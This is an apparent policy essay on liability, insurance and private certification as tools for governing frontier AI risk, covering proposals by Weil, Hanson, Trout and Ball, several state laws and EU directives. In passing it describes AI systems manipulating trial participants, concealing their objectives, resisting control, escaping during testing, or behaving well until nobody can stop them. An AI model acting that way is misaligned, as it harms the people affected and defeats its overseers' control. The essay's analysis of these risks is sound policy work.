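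Even strict liability does little to deter harms larger than a firm could pay for. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for the injuries and also for the risk it took that a more patient system would have hidden its aims until it could escape human control. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and regulators would set the amount based on an estimate of the most harm a system is likely to do.

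Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the firm and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected payment is only $20 million, leaving $980 million uncovered. Suppose the system also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Punitive damages of $9.8 billion for that accident would add $980 million to the firm's expected payment, so it would bear the full expected harm. It could afford the award as long as ordinary damages for the smaller accident stayed below $10.2 billion.

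The result depends heavily on how often warning accidents occur. Under Weil's rule, if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. The example has 100 warning accidents per catastrophe, so the limit is about $2 trillion. If the chance of a warning accident were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the award would need to be $98 billion, which this firm could not pay.

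American courts probably wouldn't award $9.8 billion for a near miss. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. For $9.8 billion to be nine times the ordinary damages, the firm's accident would have to do about $1.1 billion of ordinary damage, and a badly run drug trial would do far less. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bars insurers from paying punitive damages, so compulsory insurance there would leave out the part of the liability meant to deter catastrophes. State legislatures could change some of these rules, but not the constitutional limit.

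It is also doubtful that warning accidents would come before a catastrophe. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his proposal fails for dangers that give no warning. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which suggests that warnings could become rarer as models improve. Weil's proposal could also make warnings rarer, because a developer could avoid the punitive damages by training away the clumsy failures without fixing the underlying fault. The catastrophe would then remain as likely as before.

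In an abstract that Robinette posted, the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to the strict liability itself. Many victims already have health or other insurance, so a business's liability insurance covers the same injuries a second time, and customers bear the cost through higher prices. They could end up worse off even if strict liability made products safer. This objection is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries, because victims' own policies would often exclude a catastrophic loss or run out.

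### Hanson's multiplier

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a related scheme in his essay *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its makers lose control. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but would have developers pay extra when a smaller accident resembles it. His formula for damages is (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, M is a fixed amount, F is a number greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception and resistance to the owner's control. With F set at 2 and M ignored, a $10 million harm with five signs would cost the developer $320 million. Hanson would require developers to insure against these damages.

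A court could apply this formula without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, an advantage over Weil's proposal. But nothing ties the result to the size of the risk, and lawmakers would have to choose M and F more or less arbitrarily. Some of the signs, such as acting as an agent and handling a wide range of tasks, have become normal features of AI products. Anthropic says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. If most accidents involve several signs, the formula no longer singles out near misses and works more like a general tax on AI accidents. The insurance requirement has the same problem as Weil's, since insurers that balk at $500 million of cover will not take on a multiple of it.

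### Trout's two mandates

Trout considers how the law could create the missing cover. One option is a broad, shallow mandate, which would make many AI companies carry modest cover and let them use captives. He expects little from it because he thinks insurers do less good where accidents are small and frequent. He prefers a narrow, deep mandate, which would require only a few leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would bar them from using captives.

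A captive insurer does not create moral hazard, because the parent company still bears its own losses, but Trout objects that it adds no independent check. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already use captives. Trout expects other large developers to do the same once insurers write more exclusions, and smaller rivals to go without cover or pay very high premiums.

Trout would like developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would pay according to its risk and how much it deploys. All of them would share the cost of an accident at any one of them, which would give them a reason to watch one another's safety and fund safety research together. No single member would control the board. Federal law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. If developers refused to form one, Trout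 would have the government require the coverage and make insurers offer it through a shared pool, at higher premiums.

A mutual with four or five members would spread risk poorly, and most of its money would come from the same companies whose solvency is in doubt. The members would also be rivals who would have to let a jointly owned body examine their unreleased models. They might agree on lenient standards that suit them all.

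The $2 billion minimum also looks small now, at about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's cash. Even at 10 percent of the limit, the premium would be $200 million a year, while EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 alone. That premium would not make Anthropic slow down. The mandate could still do some good by giving an outside inspector the power to refuse cover, but that power comes from the law that makes cover compulsory.

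### Nuclear power and September 11

Nuclear power is Trout's main evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe with very little data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, or one every four years for a fleet of 100 reactors. A government report estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the same fleet. Trout says only the insurers' estimate proved correct to within a factor of ten.

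This is only one estimate, and insurers had an interest in a high figure because it justified higher premiums. Reactors also change slowly, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Still, the estimate shows that officials can be badly wrong about a risk they regulate. Similar errors could greatly change the damages awarded under Weil's proposal. If an expert persuaded the court in the invented example that the risk was fifty times lower, the $9.8 billion award would shrink to $196 million.

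Insurers also inspect nuclear plants and rate their safety, and Trout partly credits them for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the same plants, so nobody can say how much the insurers contributed. The precedent for a mutual is also weaker than it looks, because the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to its members' own plants, which they already had strong reasons to prevent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurers, covers harm to the public.

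Before September 11, 2001, insurers covered terrorism without charging for it separately. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly limited the cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required terrorism insurance for their loans, so major construction projects stalled until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew in the same way. They sensibly conclude that insurers should study and price these risks beforehand. But the episode also shows that private insurers may leave just after a disaster, when their inspections would be most useful.

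### Government backstops

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 created one kind of government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. The Treasury now pays 80 percent of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible and charges nothing in advance. The program is capped at $100 billion a year. This keeps terrorism insurance available, but gives insurers little reason to reduce the losses that taxpayers would bear. The moral hazard would be worse for AI, because a developer decides what to train and when to release it, whereas the owner of an office tower can do little to prevent a terrorist attack.

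Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident exceeds that amount, every reactor operator contributes to a fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. Operators owe nothing above the total, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm. Weil rejects a cap for AI because, although it helps compensate victims quickly, it does little to prevent catastrophes.

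Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for insuring disasters too large for private insurers, and spend the money on safety. The premium would work like a tax on risk, affecting developers before anything went wrong. It could also reduce moral hazard, because developers may already expect a free bailout. But the government would have to set the right price. If it had charged nuclear reactor owners based on its own risk estimate in the 1970s, the premium would have been one-fiftieth of what the insurers' estimate implied.

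Trout and colleagues also mention catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, but bondholders would have little say over a developer's safety practices.

Some harms fall outside all these schemes. Weil notes that nobody could sue over AI-driven election interference, and that the threat of damages has little effect on government officials. Human extinction would leave no one to sue or compensate. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make it less likely. This is plausible where extinction and smaller catastrophes would have the same cause, such as weak safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon. It is less plausible for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because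 its developer would have an excellent claims record until then. For dangers that are unlikely to be preceded by warning signs, Weil himself says lawmakers may need to consider requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

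## Laws that give private certifiers and insurers a role

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the goals of AI regulation and private regulators find the methods. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) An agency that approved AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, would need good tests, and they doubt that governments can invent such tests as fast as AI changes. They also object to leaving regulation to AI companies and industry standards bodies, because they think elected governments should decide how much danger or discrimination to accept.

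### Regulatory markets

The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a license by showing that their methods can achieve it. Each carmaker must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes requirements, monitors the carmaker and can fine it. It might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving. The government checks the results and can revoke the license of a regulator whose clients have too many accidents. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the government sets the required level.

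Unlike an insurer, a licensed private regulator doesn't have to pay for the harm it fails to prevent, though it may lose its license and future fees if, for example, its clients' cars crash too often. But it can work on problems that rarely lead to insurance claims, such as poor access to credit. The scheme also doesn't depend on courts holding anyone liable, because the law requires companies to hire a regulator.

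For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark use the example of someone using a model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. To get a license, the company would have to convince a panel of experts that its tests give "high confidence" that a model doesn't make it easier for non-state groups to produce certain toxins. The panel would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its criteria as it learned more.

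This is much harder than counting car crashes. A careful red-teaming company and a careless one would probably both have a record of no biological attacks, so the panel would have to judge their methods instead. Judging methods takes much of the expertise that governments are said to lack. There may also be too few frontier developers to support several competing regulators, and Hadfield and Clark accept that competition could fail for this reason.

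Hadfield and Clark also describe two cases in which governments relied on private checks and supervised them badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for mistaken ratings and had no formal government oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work and had far too little money to supervise the company before the 737 MAX crashes. They conclude that regulatory markets would still need a well-funded government with its own technical staff.

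### Ball's safe harbor

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight, with a reward for developers that accept it. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would certify AI systems or developers under a government license. A developer that passed a yearly audit would get a safe harbor, so nobody could sue it in tort when customers misused its models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing and began defrauding people. It would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

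Ball compares AI to the telephone network, because people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He thinks a court could find nearly any misuse of AI foreseeable, since people use intelligence in almost everything they do. Judges and juries without expertise would then write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arose. Victims would tend to sue the richest company, even if another was more at fault. Only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims.

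He also recalls that uncertain liability caused an insurance crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day care providers and even towns could not afford cover or get it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use liability to create an insurance market, because insurers withdraw if they can't predict what courts will award.

The telephone comparison is less convincing. A phone company can do little about what callers say, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people making them. Ball lists resisting such attacks and monitoring use among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. His safe harbor would also protect a certified developer from liability for ordinary negligence, leaving victims to recover what they could from the criminal.

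A full safe harbor would also remove most of the reason to insure against misuse. The private auditor alone would then have to check a developer's safeguards, with none of its own money at stake.

To deter lenient auditing, Ball would let the government revoke an auditor's license, which would end the safe harbor for all its clients. If two developers chose the most lenient auditor and one of them caused a disaster, both could lose their protection, so each has a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. But there are so few frontier developers that revoking one license might suddenly expose much of the industry to lawsuits, and officials could be reluctant to do it. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct.

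He would also accept weaker protection. The safe harbor could cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Or a certificate could create a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

### California removes the shield

Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813. The April 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by certified models, and the attorney general would have chosen the private certifiers (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, legislators had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The January 2026 version proposed a state commission on AI standards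 and safety (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 omits both the commission and the shield. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organizations, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have considered a good audit anyway, so developers gain little legal protection by volunteering for an audit.

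AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The bill still passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 53 to 4. Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

The law's reporting requirements won't give the state much evidence of whether verification works. Each organization must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on how many systems it assessed, how many failed or what harm the systems later caused.

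### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut offers companies a somewhat clearer benefit. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organizations for a pilot program. The section takes effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Each applicant must list the harms it will check for, define an acceptable level of risk for each, and explain how it will measure the results. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the state as setting the pilot's safety outcomes. Under the act, though, the private applicant proposes them and the department decides whether to approve the applicant, whereas Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to set them.

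A company can use its certificate as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only if the approved program covers that harm. Suppose an organization is approved to check models for dangerous medical advice. A company it certified could show the certificate to a jury if bad advice injured a patient, but not if the company's agent damaged a customer's equipment. The jury could still find the company liable. The company can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, in its *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), interprets the provision as also barring a company from using the certificate if the company acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

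This could distort the price of insurance. A certificate that persuades juries saves the insurer money even if the certified model is no safer than before, so an insurer might offer a discount for certification that prevents no accidents. Cyber insurers similarly supply lawyers who reduce their clients' liability but not the number of break-ins.

Connecticut holds its verifiers to results more firmly than California does. The department can remove an organization if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the organization was supposed to prevent, and a serious weakness in the organization's methods was the cause. A verifier must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data or intended use. However, the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the section takes effect. It will spend part of that time choosing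 the organizations, and few lawsuits over verified models will have reached a verdict by then.

### Who pays the certifier

In August 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticized all of these proposals because developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers, so a strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. The essay applies this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations. Compulsory verification doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because developers could still look for the most lenient organization.

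California's law deals with part of the problem. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its pay can't depend on the result. The verifier may still hope the company will hire it again. According to Fathom, Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from a common fund, with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. A common fund would protect strict evaluators better than California's rule does, provided developers could not choose who received the money. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors, which Fathom considers the weakest of the recent proposals.

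The Institute's essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also stands to lose money. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, and insurers, too, compete by asking fewer questions, as they did in cyber insurance. A lenient insurer does eventually pay for its mistakes, but only up to the policy limit. For frontier AI, that limit would be so low that an insurer would have little reason to care whether a disaster cost $10 billion or $1 trillion.

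Insurance and certification could also work together. CSIS argues that this market's most basic failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. A licensed verifier could supply that information, and according to a Fortune commentary on the FRONTIER Act (2026), independent verification will help insurance markets emerge. As with AIUC-1, insurers could stop accepting a verifier's certificates if the companies it certified made too many claims, but it would take them decades to notice that a verifier was bad at preventing rare catastrophes.

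Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects that private governance could keep the government from developing its own capacity. If the best testers work for private verifiers, a public agency may have nobody who can tell a good verifier from a bad one. Hadfield and Clark reply in effect that governments already struggle to hire such people, and that supervising five or ten regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies. Their argument is reasonable if the government spends the savings on a small expert staff. Connecticut gave its pilot to a department that also oversees liquor permits, cannabis and home improvement contractors, and told it to run the program "within available appropriations". A department in that position could easily come to rely on what the verifiers tell it.

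### Europe considered compulsory insurance

The European Union debated an insurance mandate years before American states took up verification. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. It proposed capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury from a single operation of a system, and at €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. These caps might suit an accident with a delivery robot. The $2 billion minimum that Trout proposes for frontier developers is hundreds of times larger.

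The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission wanted to try these milder measures first and reconsider strict liability and insurance in a review five years after the directive took effect in national law. It worried that heavier duties would slow the adoption of AI, especially by small companies.

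Insurers did not want the mandate either, even though it would have brought them customers. Their trade body, Insurance Europe, argued that compulsory cover needs plenty of claims data and a well-developed market, and that AI systems differ too much for a single scheme. This is a good argument against making every user of a high-risk system buy the same policy, but a weaker one against a mandate for a handful of developers, whose insurers could examine each one separately. A mandate that waits for claims data may also come only after a disaster.

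In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. A court can presume a defect if the case is so technically complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving one.

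The directive doesn't require anyone to buy insurance, but it gives companies a stronger reason to do so. But only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A business that loses money because an AI agent paid the wrong supplier can't use it to recover the loss. The directive also doesn't address developers that don't have enough assets to pay damages.

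### What direct rules can do

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes duties on frontier developers whether or not anyone sues. Nolan (2025) reports in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that it requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols. Each large developer must publish a framework for its frontier models, follow it, and explain how it uses national and international standards. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Governor Newsom's office (2025) adds that the law protects employees who disclose significant health and safety risks, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and directs a state department to recommend updates every year.

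Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came to about $1 million every 16 minutes, and a fine of that size won't make a developer bear the cost of a disaster. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 itself relies mostly on publicity, whistleblowers and developers' wish to avoid breaking the law.

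The law's reporting requirements may be more useful than its fines. Schwarcz and Wolff, who prefer reporting rules to heavier liability, expect such rules to build up data on known risks, the safeguards companies are trying, and how well those safeguards work. Insurers could use this information too. An underwriter could read a developer's published framework, make cover conditional on following it, and raise the premium if the developer weakened it. The incident reports will help less, because the state will publish only anonymized summaries. To find out which developer had the incidents, an insurer would have to make sharing the reports a condition of cover.

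A regulator can also act on harms that are spread too widely for anyone to file a claim. When the California legislature passed SB 813, *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, listed election tampering and widespread job losses among the risks of AI. Insurance does little about such harms, but a government could ban a particular use of AI or tax the companies that profit from it.

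Governments can also stop a deployment. Fathom explains that under a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, verification organizations would report dangerous systems to federal and state attorneys general, who could ask a court to halt them. Anthropic would let the government block a model if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. An insurer can block a release only if the law or a customer requires insurance.

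Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same gaps in knowledge as insurers. Neither knows which safeguards work best on the most capable models, or how likely a catastrophe is. But an insurer needs an estimate of that likelihood to set a premium, while a regulator can order a developer to wait until there is better evidence. This makes regulators more useful when evidence is limited, but also more likely to hold back a model that would have done no harm.
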